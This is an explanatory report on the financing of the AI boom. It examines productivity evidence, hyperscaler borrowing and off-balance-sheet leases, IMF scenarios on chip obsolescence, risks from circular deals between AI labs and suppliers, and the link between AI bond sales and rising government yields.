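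Furman is slightly more hopeful. He thinks AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but describes the signs as "debatable and not large" and visible only "if you squint".

Brynjolfsson, by contrast, saw a doubling of US productivity growth in 2025 as a sign that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, as reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026).

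Everyone in this dispute agrees that productivity growth rose, but they disagree about the cause. The Federal Reserve economists have the stronger argument for now. The improvement began before most companies had AI, so AI cannot be the main cause, and too few companies used it intensively in 2025 to double the growth rate of the whole economy.

One good year is also too short a test. US productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1947 to 2007 and has grown by 1.6 percent a year since, according to *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025) by ITIF, a think tank that studies technology policy. Adding Georgieva's half a percentage point to the recent average would raise growth to 2.1 percent, just below the earlier rate. A change of that size shows up reliably only over several years, because productivity growth varies with the business cycle.

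If companies were already producing much more per worker, some would probably need fewer workers. But Georgieva wrote in her article that AI had had no apparent effect on the job market as a whole. IMF research on Asia and the Pacific, however, found that employers' demand for workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 10 percent, while demand for people who can use AI had grown.

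### Why optimists expect more

Most of the evidence on productivity comes from companies that used older models, and models are improving quickly. Carollo and colleagues cite work by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, showing that new models can complete increasingly long software tasks. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms make models three times more efficient every year.

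Task length matters because of the bottleneck in software. An assistant that only writes code leaves the planning and testing to people, while an agent that can work through a whole task also takes over some of those stages. In the example above, if AI also halved the remaining 64 hours, a release would take about 45 hours instead of 77, and the team could produce more than twice as many releases as it did without AI. On this view, the disappointing results so far are a poor guide to the next few years. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity.

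Optimists can also point to past sceptics who were badly wrong. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine. The United States was already well into a productivity boom driven by information technology. But internet shares still collapsed, so the example is less reassuring for investors.

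Rapid improvement has a similar drawback. If the cost of a piece of AI work falls by two thirds in a year and competition forces companies to pass on the saving, customers have to buy three times as much work to keep revenue level. So far they have bought far more than that, as Anthropic's growth shows. Freely downloadable models could add to the pressure on prices. In the surveys that Carollo and colleagues cite, fewer than 6 percent of American consumers who use AI, and a similar share of businesses, were using these models. But the models' share was growing quickly on services popular with heavy users.

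### What would settle the question

Weak productivity figures alone cannot settle the question, because the J-curve predicts weak figures at first. Someone who believes in this lag can explain away several more disappointing years. A fairer test would compare companies that reorganised their work around AI early with similar companies that did not. If the early adopters are not clearly ahead after two or three years, the lag is no longer a convincing explanation for the weak figures.

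If AI is speeding up productivity growth, growth should rise most in the industries that use AI most, and after they adopt it. Checking for this pattern would help to separate AI from other causes. Researchers should also count finished products that people want, since the software results show how far these can lag behind the amount of work done.

The best evidence that AI companies are earning enough to justify the spending would be customers outside the industry renewing their contracts at prices that cover the full cost of computing, including replacement chips. Revenue from other AI companies is weaker evidence because it may stop when investment does.

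Even if AI passes these tests, it could do so too late for some investors. AI might add half a percentage point to growth every year from 2030, as Georgieva hopes, but a company with large payments due in 2028 could run out of money before then. A company that built its data centres from its own profits could wait for the returns, but one that borrowed would have to persuade its lenders to wait too.

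## How much of the AI build-out rests on debt?

Morgan Stanley estimated in July 2025 that loans and bonds would cover about 40 percent of the cost of new data centres through 2028, or $1.15 trillion of $2.9 trillion. The IMF reproduced this estimate in its April 2026 Global Financial Stability Report. The share of debt is probably higher now, because hyperscalers have raised their spending plans since July 2025 and sold far more bonds than the bank expected.

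### Why hyperscalers began to borrow

Hyperscalers used to pay for data centres with money from established businesses such as advertising and software. A company's operating cash flow is the cash its business brings in. Its free cash flow is what remains after investment, and the company can use this money to pay dividends, buy back its own shares or repay debt.

Investment has grown much faster than operating cash flow. The bond investor PIMCO projects that it will absorb 94 percent of that cash in 2026, up from less than 50 percent in 2024, according to MetaTrader's *AI Hyperscalers Are Taking on Debt*.

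| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (mostly forecasts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment by the five largest US hyperscalers | About $270 billion | About $380 billion | $750–800 billion |
| Investment as a share of operating cash flow | Under 50% | No figure | 94% |
| Bonds issued by hyperscalers | About $30 billion a year on average in 2020–24 | $70 billion to over $100 billion | Over $200 billion |
| Share of the world's new investment-grade bonds | Under 1% | No figure | About 10% |

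The lower investment forecast for 2026, from S&P Global, equals 38 percent of the companies' revenue, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*. The higher forecast is from Morgan Stanley, as reported by FXStreet (2026), which adds that spending will be nearly double the 2025 level and triple that of 2024. FXStreet seems to apply those ratios to 2027, when the bank expects $1.1 trillion, but they match the 2025 total only if they refer to 2026. The 2024 figure in the table is based on the 2026 reading.

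In 2024, the companies invested $270 billion, less than half of their operating cash flow, which left them roughly $270 billion or more in free cash flow. In 2026, investment of $750 billion would leave them about $50 billion.

A company in that position could avoid borrowing if it cut its dividends and share buybacks. But companies differ widely from the average, and some borrow early for later projects. In April, IMF staff still described hyperscalers' free cash flow as high, because earnings had kept pace with investment. By October, they found that free cash flow was falling fast and debt was becoming more necessary, according to Stan (2026), in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*.

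Hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). Eufinger and Sakasai (2026) note in *An AI debt wave meets uneven balance-sheet risk* that this was over three times the average of the previous five years. S&P Global counts only $70 billion for 2025, probably because analysts include different companies and types of debt. It counts $115 billion for the first quarter of 2026 alone, and Barclays expects more than $200 billion for the whole year.

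Most of these bonds are investment-grade, meaning rating agencies judge them unlikely to default. The IMF's figure of about 10 percent refers to investment-grade bonds issued worldwide. Stan and The Culled Criterion's *IMF Maps Circular AI Financing Into the Investment-Grade Bond Market* (2026) both describe it that way. The latter, an AI-assisted article that draws on an IMF background paper, puts the 2024 share at 0.5 percent.

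The 10 percent is a share of new bonds, so hyperscalers' share of all existing bonds is smaller. The business school IESE expects the five largest hyperscalers to make up more than 5 percent of the investment-grade index by the end of 2026.

### Who lends, and who bears the loss

Shareholders normally lose their money before lenders do. A lender's protection depends on the borrower's income and on what the lender can seize.

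A hyperscaler that sells an ordinary company bond must repay it whatever happens to its data centres. It can use income from its other businesses to do this, so shareholders bear the losses from a failed AI project first. Bondholders, such as insurers and pension funds, go unpaid only if the whole company runs out of money. They can still lose money by selling early, because a bond's price falls when investors begin to doubt the company.

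Investors have had the most doubts about Oracle, which has a lower credit rating than the other large borrowers. Within a month of a large round of borrowing, the annual cost of insuring its debt against default rose 44 percent to 87 basis points, or 0.87 percent of the amount insured, according to The Global Treasurer's *What the $489B AI Debt Wave Means for Treasury Risk* (2026). If insurers would lose 60 percent of the amount insured in a default, that price implies about a 1.5 percent chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for taking the risk.

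Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds, outside banks and public bond markets. Some funds finance data centres, while others lend to midsize companies that help businesses use AI. If a borrower fails, the fund's investors bear the loss, and a bank that has lent to the fund may lose money too. In April, IMF staff considered the average fund's exposure to AI modest, although total private lending to the sector had grown rapidly.

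Some hyperscalers use a special-purpose company that exists only to own a particular data centre. BIS explains that the hyperscaler typically takes a minority stake in the company and signs a long lease. The company borrows the money for construction and repays it from the rent. The hyperscaler avoids a large upfront payment, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. BIS economists call this "shadow borrowing".

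Suppose a special-purpose company builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $9 billion of debt and $1 billion from its owners. When the hyperscaler's lease ends and it moves out, the company still owes $6 billion, but the site is worth only $5 billion. The owners' stake is then worthless and the lenders lose $1 billion. If the hyperscaler had guaranteed that the site would be worth at least $6 billion, it would have to pay the missing $1 billion.

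IMF staff make a similar point in the technical annexes to the April report, the first of which is *Online Annex 1.1 Basis Trade Profitability* (2026). Moving debt off its balance sheet and into a separate company may do little to reduce a hyperscaler's real risk if the hyperscaler keeps control of that company or backs its debts.

An ordinary lease also resembles debt, because the tenant has to keep paying rent even for space it no longer needs. Hyperscalers have turned to renting because they are running out of operating cash flow and because leasing is faster than building, according to slides from Columbia Business School. The rating agency Moody's counted $662 billion of leases that the five largest had signed by February 2026 but that had not yet begun, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune. PIMCO later put the total at $822 billion. None of these leases yet appeared on the companies'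 balance sheets. Leasing also leaves a company with less to fall back on, because it cannot sell or borrow against a data centre it does not own, as Moody's (2026) notes.

Companies that own and run data centres also borrow from banks. More than 25 banks took part in two loan facilities for the American operator Switch, which totalled $5 billion in 2024 and grew to $10 billion in July 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). Switch had also issued about $3.5 billion of asset-backed securities, which are bonds repaid from the income of particular assets, in this case data centres. If tenants stopped paying rent, the holders of the riskiest securities would normally take the first losses.

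Other lenders accept the chips as security. Suppose a company buys chips for $100 million, borrowing $80 million and repaying $16 million a year. After two years it owes $48 million. If the chips lose their value evenly over six years, they are still worth $67 million, enough to cover the debt. If they lose it over three years, they are worth only $33 million. A lender that had to seize and sell them would lose about $15 million, and probably more in a slump, when other lenders would be selling chips too.

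Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that rent out AI computing power, and they often borrow against their chips. According to Stan, IMF staff found in October that they carry more debt and earn less than the hyperscalers, which makes them possible weak links. A neocloud usually has no other large business to support it in a bad year. If it fails, its shareholders lose money first, then its lenders. Its landlord and chip supplier also lose a customer.

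### Data centres as commercial property

One of the April report's two boxes on AI finance treats data centres as commercial property, like offices or warehouses. Data centres had become the best-performing part of that market, and forecasters expected record leasing in 2026. Where electricity was scarce, customers were reserving space before it was built.

But the staff also saw weaknesses. A few hyperscalers rent much of the space, so the loss of a single tenant can ruin a project. The equipment goes out of date quickly, and some developers start building before they are sure of demand. Connecting to the electricity grid can take two to seven years, during which a developer may owe interest on an unfinished or idle site. In some markets, existing data centres were not fully used.

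The box gives Morgan Stanley's full breakdown of where the $2.9 trillion would come from:

| Source of money | Amount through 2028 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | $1,400 billion | 48% |
| Private credit | $800 billion | 28% |
| Private equity, venture capital, state funds and others | $350 billion | 12% |
| Company bonds | $200 billion | 7% |
| Securities backed by data centres or their mortgages | $150 billion | 5% |

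IMF staff warned in April that the total could be meaningfully higher, because hyperscalers had announced more spending since Morgan Stanley made its estimate. The bank's figure for company bonds now looks much too low, because Barclays expects hyperscalers to issue as much in 2026 alone as Morgan Stanley expected for the whole period.

The market for securities backed by data centres was still small. Companies had issued $46 billion of them since 2018, about 70 percent backed by assets such as leases and 30 percent by commercial mortgages. Different lenders suit different stages of a project, according to *How Data Center ABS and CMBS Fit in a Broader Financing Ecosystem* (2026) by SFA, an industry body for this kind of finance. Banks often lend for construction, and the developer later replaces the bank loan with longer-term debt.

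Refinancing the construction loan is a weak point. Suppose a finished data centre earns $80 million a year and lenders require its income to be at least 1.6 times the interest. The owner can then pay up to $50 million a year in interest, which supports a loan of $833 million at 6 percent but only $625 million at 8 percent. An owner with an $800 million construction loan to repay would be $175 million short at 8 percent, even if the tenant had paid every bill.

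The staff worried that AI spending might fall sharply while lenders were also becoming more cautious. Developers would then struggle to refinance their loans, and the trouble could spread to banks through their growing links with private credit funds.

### What happens if chips age early

Companies spread the cost of chips over the years they expect to use them, a practice called depreciation, so their yearly profit depends on how long they expect the chips to last. A company that buys $100 billion of chips records an expense of $16.7 billion a year if it depreciates them over six years, and $33.3 billion a year over three. If the chips bring in $40 billion a year before depreciation, the shorter life cuts yearly profit from $23.3 billion to $6.7 billion.

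Changing the estimate of the chips' useful life costs no cash, because the company has already paid for them. But if the chips do become useless after three years, the company has to replace them sooner. Over twelve years it would buy four sets instead of two, and spend $400 billion instead of $200 billion at unchanged prices. If its business does not bring in the extra $200 billion, it has to raise the money elsewhere.

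In the April report's other box, IMF staff applied this reasoning to ten hyperscalers, seven American and three Chinese. They divided the value of the companies' property and equipment by their yearly depreciation and found an average useful life of about seven years, including buildings. The most advanced chips could be out of date within two years, and the IMF annex mentions arguments for one year or less, because Nvidia now releases a new generation about every year.

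In the main scenario, all of the companies' property and equipment lasts three years instead of seven. The effect on profit depends on how much equipment a company has relative to its sales:

depreciation as a share of revenue = (property and equipment / revenue) / useful life

The ten companies' combined property and equipment equalled 46 percent of their revenue. Annual depreciation is therefore 6.6 percent of revenue if the assets last seven years and 15.3 percent if they last three. The difference of almost 9 points is close to the staff's own result, a fall of more than 9 percentage points in the operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue). In a harsher version, where property and equipment equal a full year's revenue, depreciation over three years is 33 percent of revenue a year, which eliminates the companies' combined operating profit.

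The staff then assumed that the companies would borrow all the extra money they needed to maintain their equipment. In the three-year scenario, their debt rises from $800 billion to more than $1 trillion. The price of insuring that debt against default rises by about 60 basis points, a large increase given that prices ranged from 20 to 160 basis points.

To estimate that increase, they used a version of a model by the economist Robert Merton, in which a company defaults if its assets are worth less than its debt when the debt falls due. The model measures how far away that is:

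distance to default = [ln(V/D) + (m − s²/2) × T] / (s × √T)

V is the value of the company's assets, D is its debt, m is the risk-adjusted yearly growth of the assets, s is how much their value swings, and T is the number of years until the debt is due. Equipment that wears out sooner earns a lower return, which reduces m and brings the company closer to default.

Take a company with assets of 100 and debt of 40 due in five years, whose asset value typically swings by 30 percent a year. If m is 4 percent, the distance is 1.33 and the model gives a 9 percent chance of default over the five years. If m drops to 1 percent, the distance is 1.10 and the chance is 13 percent. If lenders lose 60 percent in a default, the extra interest they need rises from about 1.1 to 1.7 percent a year, even though the company has not borrowed any more. (These inputs are invented. The staff used market data and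 company accounts.)

The staff regarded early obsolescence mainly as a business risk and did not present the scenario as a forecast of defaults. They noted that newer chips are more productive, that older ones can do less demanding work, and that companies could sell shares instead of borrowing. The assumption that buildings last only three years is also harsh. But the scenario starts from 2025 accounts, and hyperscalers now have much more equipment relative to revenue, so the same shortening of the equipment's life would hurt them more today.

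### Strong borrowers and weak links

The best argument against alarm is that the largest borrowers can easily pay their interest. In April, IMF staff found very healthy demand for hyperscalers' investment-grade bonds and judged the risks to financial stability contained. According to The Culled Criterion, the five largest companies' interest costs more than doubled in a year, to nearly $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would total about $24 billion a year, or roughly 3 percent of the operating cash flow implied by the forecasts for 2026.

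Bond investors are still lending to hyperscalers, but they have become somewhat more cautious. Since April, the extra yield they demand from these companies has risen by about 30 basis points more than for investment-grade companies in general. Even Alphabet and Meta have had to offer slightly higher yields to sell such large amounts of debt, according to Eufinger and Sakasai.

The companies' investment gives more reason for concern than their interest payments. When IMF staff scored AI companies' finances in April, they counted investment above 35.9 percent of revenue as a sign of high vulnerability. S&P Global forecasts that the five largest hyperscalers will exceed that threshold, at 38 percent, although they still scored well on debt and profitability in April.

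Hyperscalers can cut their investment if money becomes tight, which makes their bonds safer but takes revenue away from their suppliers. IMF staff expected them to account for 70 percent of $3.4 trillion in AI investment by 2029. If they cut back, construction firms, power suppliers, chipmakers and data centre operators would lose business at the same time, and those with the most debt would be the first to miss payments. Circular deals, of which IMF staff reviewed 14, would carry some of the losses back to the hyperscalers.

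Hyperscalers and chip developers together have more than 70 percent of the AI industry's revenue and debt, so a failure among the smaller companies might not threaten the financial system by itself. But a hyperscaler's high credit rating does not protect a fund that has lent to a neocloud. In a downturn, the hyperscaler might keep that rating partly by cancelling the orders the neocloud relies on to repay its loans.

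## What is circular financing, and why could its losses arrive together?

In a circular deal, a company funds an AI firm that promises to buy the company's products. Georgieva describes the usual form, in which hyperscalers invest in the labs that build the most advanced models, and the labs buy data centre capacity from them. The losses could arrive together because they all depend on the same AI firm. If its business disappoints, it orders less, its shares lose value and its debts become harder to repay.

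### How a deal works

Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind in November 2025. Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Azure would provide it using Nvidia's chips, which Microsoft has to buy. Some of Nvidia's investment can therefore return to Nvidia through Anthropic and Microsoft.

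The two investments cover at most half of the order, so Anthropic has to get at least $15 billion from its customers or other investors.

A deal like this can let a supplier report a profit even as its cash falls. Say a cloud company pays $1 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on computing that costs the cloud company $600 million to provide. The cloud company records $1 billion of revenue and $400 million of profit, and it owns shares it values at $1 billion, but it has $600 million less cash than before.

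In effect, the cloud company has exchanged $600 million of computing for the shares. If the shares are worth $1 billion, the profit is real, but if they turn out to be worthless, the company has given the computing away. The profit is therefore only as reliable as the share price, and a private lab's share price often comes from a funding round in which its own suppliers take part.

Companies do not always carry out the deals they announce. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Nvidia warned in a filing that the two companies might never sign a final agreement.

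### What the IMF counted

In April, the IMF noted that some AI companies were relying more on circular financing, but judged its effect on financial stability to be modest. Its staff then reviewed 14 deals made since 2023. According to Vamvakidis and Wu, investors provided about $300 billion of equity (money paid for shares) in these deals, which also involved $650 billion of debt. In exchange, the AI firms promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue.

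The companies had disclosed all 14 deals publicly, and Wu described them to Yicai as typical. The deals are not necessarily a full count or a random sample, so the totals reliably measure some very large deals but may leave out smaller or private ones. Wu also said the media had rarely reported the debt, because most articles covered only the investments and the orders.

The AI firms that received the money owe about $320 billion of the debt, according to Stan. Other companies owe the remaining $330 billion or so. Some of that is probably owed by the investors, and some by companies that build and own data centres for the AI firms, including the off-balance-sheet borrowers that BIS describes.

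The AI firms therefore received at most $620 billion from these deals, $300 billion by selling shares and $320 billion by borrowing. They promised to spend $1.4 trillion. Even if they spent all of the money on their orders, they would need another $780 billion from customers or new investors, as well as money for salaries and interest.

More than half of the promised revenue has to come from outside the deals, which weakens the common criticism that AI companies merely pass the same money around. This gap also means that suppliers are counting on sales that their customers cannot yet pay for.

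EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Warns AI Financing Loop Tops $1 Trillion, Risks Growth* (2026), which draws on Georgieva's November interview with CNBC, reports that the IMF put circular financing at just over $1 trillion, about two thirds of it debt. This is close to the total for the 14 deals, whose $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt add up to $950 billion, 68 percent of it debt. Rounding or a few new deals could explain the difference.

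The $1.4 trillion measures promised orders, so it should not be added to the $1 trillion. Headlines about "$1.4 trillion in circular deals" and "a $1 trillion loop" describe two sides of largely the same deals. Georgieva called the $1 trillion relatively small, though growing fast. It equals a little under 1 percent of the world's yearly output.

### Wrong-way risk

Banks use the term "wrong-way risk" for an exposure that loses value just when the party behind it becomes unable to pay. For example, a bank might lend to a company and accept the company's own shares as security. The bank needs the security only if the company fails, and by then the shares are worth little.

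IMF staff applied the term to circular deals because investments in the AI firms lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired", as Stan quotes the report. A supplier's shares in a lab and its orders from that lab both depend on whether the lab succeeds, so they can lose value together.

Owning shares in a customer makes a supplier much more likely to lose its investment and its orders together. For example, a supplier might own shares in one company and have large orders from another, each with a 10 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the supplier loses both the shares and the orders in one year out of 100. If the shares and the orders involve the same company, the supplier loses both in one year out of ten. Its average loss is the same in either case, but the worst outcome is ten times as likely when only one company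 is involved.

Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI shows how large such a position can become. In October 2025, the companies announced that Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that roughly $280 billion, or about 45 percent, of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue was due from OpenAI.

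Many deals do not necessarily spread the risk. According to Stan, a handful of AI firms hold most of the financing and have made most of the revenue promises. If three suppliers invest in the same lab, its failure hurts all three at once.

Circular deals also connect strong companies to weak ones. The October report separates "core" AI firms from the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*. The failure of a firm outside the core could still hurt some of the strongest companies in the industry, because in circular deals they invest in the weaker firm and also expect it to be a major customer.

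### A deal at one hundredth of the size

Wu called the combined losses a "triple whammy": the investor loses its equity, the debt in the deal becomes hard to repay, and the promised revenue does not arrive. A model deal at one hundredth of the IMF's totals shows who would bear each loss. A supplier invests $3 billion in an AI firm, which promises to buy $14 billion of computing over several years. The AI firm borrows $3.2 billion from lenders who have first claim on its assets. The supplier borrows the remaining $3.3 billion of the debt to build data centres.

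The AI firm then pays for only half of its orders, or $7 billion. That is a harsh assumption, because the firm received $6.2 billion from the deal. If it spent all of that on its orders, it would need only $0.8 billion more from customers or other investors to reach $7 billion.

The supplier's loss depends on when the AI firm cuts its orders and whether the AI firm survives. Providing the cancelled computing would have cost the supplier $4.9 billion, leaving a profit of $2.1 billion. If the AI firm gives enough warning, the supplier avoids the whole cost and loses only the profit. If the AI firm fails after the supplier has built most of the capacity, the supplier might avoid only $2 billion of the cost and lose $5 billion.

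| Loss | AI firm cuts orders early and survives | AI firm fails halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's shares in the AI firm | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Supplier's cancelled orders | $2.1 billion | $5 billion |
| AI firm's lenders | None | $1.2 billion |
| Supplier's lenders | None | None |
| Total | $3.6 billion | $9.2 billion |

In the milder case, the AI firm's shares lose half their value but it keeps paying its lenders. In the harsher one, a buyer pays $2 billion for what is left of the AI firm. All of that goes to the lenders, who are still owed $3.2 billion, and the shareholders get nothing. The supplier's own lenders are safe in both cases because the supplier can repay them from its other businesses. (The IMF's totals determine the size of the deal. The costs, share prices and sale price are invented.)

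Adding up the headline amounts would overstate the losses. The $3 billion of equity, $6.5 billion of debt and $7 billion of cancelled orders total $16.5 billion, while the loss in the harsher case is $9.2 billion. The loss is smaller because lenders usually recover part of their money and lost revenue is larger than lost profit. The supplier's $3.3 billion of debt also paid for capacity whose cost is already included in the loss on the orders, so counting both would double-count that cost.

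### Does one investor bear all three losses?

In the model, the supplier bears two of the three losses, on its shares and its orders, and the AI firm's lenders bear the third. Wu's phrase is accurate for the deal as a whole, but a single company bears all three losses only if it also lends to the AI firm or guarantees its debts.

Google, for example, gave such a guarantee in August 2025, when it agreed to back about $3.2 billion of lease payments that Fluidstack, a neocloud, owed to the data centre owner TeraWulf. In return, Google received the right to buy TeraWulf shares. If Fluidstack stops paying rent, Google may have to pay it, and the TeraWulf shares will probably lose value too. In the model, a supplier that had guaranteed the AI firm's debt would also have to cover the lenders' $1.2 billion loss, raising its own loss from $8 billion to $9.2 billion.

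An investment fund can bear all three losses without having signed any of these deals. A pension fund, for example, might own shares in the supplier, shares in the AI firm and some of the AI firm's debt. Its managers may treat these as separate investments, but one failure would reduce the value of all three.

Whether the losses spread further depends largely on the supplier's finances. A profitable hyperscaler could absorb the $8 billion and still repay its lenders, but a heavily indebted neocloud might fail too and pass the loss on to its own lenders. If all 14 real deals failed as badly as the model deal, the suppliers would lose about $800 billion, roughly a year's operating cash flow for the five largest hyperscalers. It is extremely unlikely that all 14 would fail at once, but more likely than if 14 unrelated firms had made the promises.

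After a loss, the supplier may also stop funding other AI firms, which then have to cut their own orders. EconoTimes reports an estimate by the UBS analyst Tim Arcuri that a pullback in Nvidia's financing could remove $50 billion or more from the system. That is about 5 percent of Georgieva's total, but the effect on orders could be larger, since other investors may have joined a deal partly because Nvidia was in it.

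### The case for supplier finance

Companies have long financed their own customers. General Motors set up a lending business for car buyers in 1919, and aircraft makers have helped airlines pay for planes. A supplier often understands the customer's business better than a bank does, and it can resell or reuse the equipment if the customer stops paying.

Supplier finance is useful when a customer has real demand but too little cash. An AI lab may have to reserve computing power years before its own customers pay for the models that run on it. If the lab cannot raise the money elsewhere, a supplier's investment lets it serve those customers sooner.

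Equity also has an advantage over a loan, because a lab never has to repay it. A bad year lowers the value of the supplier's stake in the lab but does not push the lab into default. Because the supplier shares in the lab's long-term profits, it has a reason to care whether the lab can use what it buys.

These are good arguments for the $300 billion of equity, but they do not apply to the $650 billion of debt. The supplier also records revenue from a sale immediately, while a loss on its shares in the customer may take years to appear, so a manager under pressure to meet a quarterly target may fund a customer that should be buying less.

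The loop also makes it hard to see how much demand comes from real customers, as Wilkins notes in *Economists Horrified by What AI Industry Has Done to Global Economy* (2026). In a November 2025 memo to analysts, Nvidia said it did not rely on financing its customers to increase revenue, and that they paid within 53 days on average. Prompt payment does not settle the question, because a customer can pay on time with money it has just raised from a supplier. The share of a lab's computing bill that its own customers' payments cover would be better evidence.

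### The telecom precedent

Telecom equipment makers financed many of their customers in the late 1990s. By the autumn of 2000, the American company Lucent had committed about $8 billion, roughly a quarter of its yearly revenue, to customer financing. In 1998, it had agreed to lend Winstar, a young company that provided wireless internet connections to businesses, up to $2 billion to buy Lucent's equipment and services.

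Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001, after Lucent refused to lend it more money. Lucent lost a customer and much of what that customer owed it at the same time. A US bankruptcy court later found that Lucent had pressed Winstar to buy equipment long before Winstar needed it, to increase Lucent's own revenue. In 2009, an appeals court upheld the ruling against Lucent.

Winstar was one of many such failures. Investors had stopped funding new telecom companies, so Lucent's customers ran short of money at the same time, and Lucent's yearly revenue fell by more than half between 2000 and 2002. Today's AI suppliers have the same weakness, because many of their largest customers still depend on investors to pay their bills.

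The suppliers are in a much better position than Lucent was. The investment forecasts for 2026 imply that the five largest hyperscalers have about $2 trillion of combined yearly revenue. Even if they had provided all $300 billion of the equity, it would equal about 15 percent of that revenue, compared with a quarter for Lucent. They also have large businesses that do not depend on AI labs, whereas Lucent sold mainly to telecom companies. But including all $650 billion of debt would raise the figure to almost half of their yearly revenue.

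Demand also looks stronger now, because AI companies are still short of computing power, whereas telecom companies had laid far more fibre than they could use. But the telecom companies did not think they were overbuilding either. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, although the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Even that very fast growth was too slow for companies that had borrowed expecting more.

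## How are rising government bond yields tied to the AI boom?

The AI boom is one cause of the rise in government bond yields, though probably a smaller one than oil prices or public debt. Rising yields could affect the boom more than the boom affects yields, because they reduce what investors will pay for AI companies' future profits and make those companies' debt more expensive. When Yicai asked Wu which of the three risks was most likely to start the next crisis, he pointed to bond yields, because government bonds are the foundation of financial markets.

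### How far yields have risen

The average ten-year government bond yield of the G7 countries rose by more than 1.1 percentage points between February and September 2026, to its highest level in nearly two decades (AsiaOne, *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation*, 2026). The US ten-year yield passed 5 percent in mid-September (Euronews, *US 10-year Treasury yield breaches 5% as global bond sell-off deepens*, 2026) and kept rising.

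In the week of 5–9 October, ten-year yields reached about 5.36 percent in the United States, 5.53 percent in Britain and 4.97 percent in France, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). The US yield was at its highest since 2002, Britain's since 2007, Germany's since 2009 and Japan's since 1996.

Yields of about 5 percent were common before the 2008 financial crisis, and Vamvakidis and Wu suggest that they may simply be returning to those levels. But governments owe much more now, so the same yield costs them more. In *Rising Sovereign Yields Raise the Fiscal Stakes*, Dabla-Norris and Valdes (2026) project that the average interest rate on government debt will rise from 2.3 percent in 2021 to 3.7 percent by 2031. They expect US interest payments to reach 5.7 percent of GDP by 2031, about twice the pre-pandemic 2.8 percent. AsiaOne reports a 2031 share of 5.3 percent.

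### Oil, debt and the term premium

Economists divide the yield on a long bond into two parts:

ten-year yield = average short-term rate expected over ten years + term premium

If investors expect short-term rates to average 4 percent over a government bond's life and want an extra 1 percentage point for tying up their money, the bond's yield is 5 percent. They want that extra return, called the term premium, because inflation or heavy government borrowing could reduce the bond's value before it matures. Economists can't observe the term premium directly, so they estimate it with models.

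Both parts of bond yields have risen since the Middle East conflict began, according to 后's account of the October GFSR. Investors expected more inflation and therefore higher central bank rates. They also wanted a larger term premium, mainly because of persistent deficits, high public debt and the many new bonds governments would have to sell. The term premium was at the upper end of its historical range, especially in advanced economies.

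News about oil and interest rates often arrived together. In late August, for example, renewed fighting in the Gulf pushed up oil prices, and the chair of the US Federal Reserve hinted at tighter policy (Chivers, 2026, *Global bond yields hit highest levels in decades*).

Wu told Yicai that higher energy prices explained more than half of the overall rise in yields since the conflict began, though the share varied by country. Other factors, including doubts about public finances, explained much of the rest. Expensive oil can raise both parts of the formula, because it leads investors to expect higher central bank rates and makes inflation harder to predict, which can raise the term premium. Wu's split between energy and other factors therefore does not correspond to the formula's two parts.

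If Wu's estimate also holds for the G7 average, factors other than energy added at most about half a percentage point to bond yields. Public debt accounts for much of that, so the AI boom has probably added no more than a few tenths of a point.

### How the AI boom raises yields

AI companies compete with governments for investors. A pension fund that wants a safe long-term income can buy a Treasury (a US government bond) or a bond from Microsoft. If companies offer many more long bonds, governments may have to pay higher yields to sell theirs. On 1 September, Georgieva named AI companies' bond sales among the causes of rising yields, according to the Thai news site RYT9. *IMF warns bond yields face disorderly spike on debt and AI risks* (Randall, 2026) reports that IMF staff thought these sales added to the pressure but were not the main cause.

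The amounts support that judgement. Dabla-Norris and Valdes put the world's primary deficit, which is government borrowing before interest payments, at about 3.3 percent of GDP in 2026, or roughly $4 trillion. The $200 billion of bonds that hyperscalers may sell this year equals only about 5 percent of that. Governments also have to sell bonds to pay interest and replace old debt.

Still, even a small unexpected increase in the supply of bonds can move yields temporarily. Xinhua cites research by the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund for governments, showing that when the United States sells about $25 billion more Treasuries than investors expected, Germany's ten-year yield rises by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points for about ten trading days. Hyperscalers may sell around $100 billion more bonds in 2026 than in 2025. The German estimate cannot simply be scaled up to that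 amount, because investors knew much of this borrowing was coming and company bonds are not perfect substitutes for government bonds.

The boom can also raise yields even if AI companies don't borrow. Dabla-Norris and Valdes attribute the rise partly to strong investment demand and higher expected growth linked to AI. When companies want to build more, they compete for workers, equipment and savings. People who expect to be richer may save less. Both tend to raise interest rates, and central banks may raise them further if the extra spending adds to inflation.

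Optimists hope that growth from AI will make public debt easier to bear and so bring yields down again. If a government's debt equals 100 percent of GDP and its economy grows half a percentage point faster each year, as Georgieva hopes AI will allow, debt falls by about 0.5 percent of GDP a year relative to what it would have been. That is a large part of the 0.7 percent of GDP that governments would have to cut from the world's primary deficit to stabilise debt in 2026.

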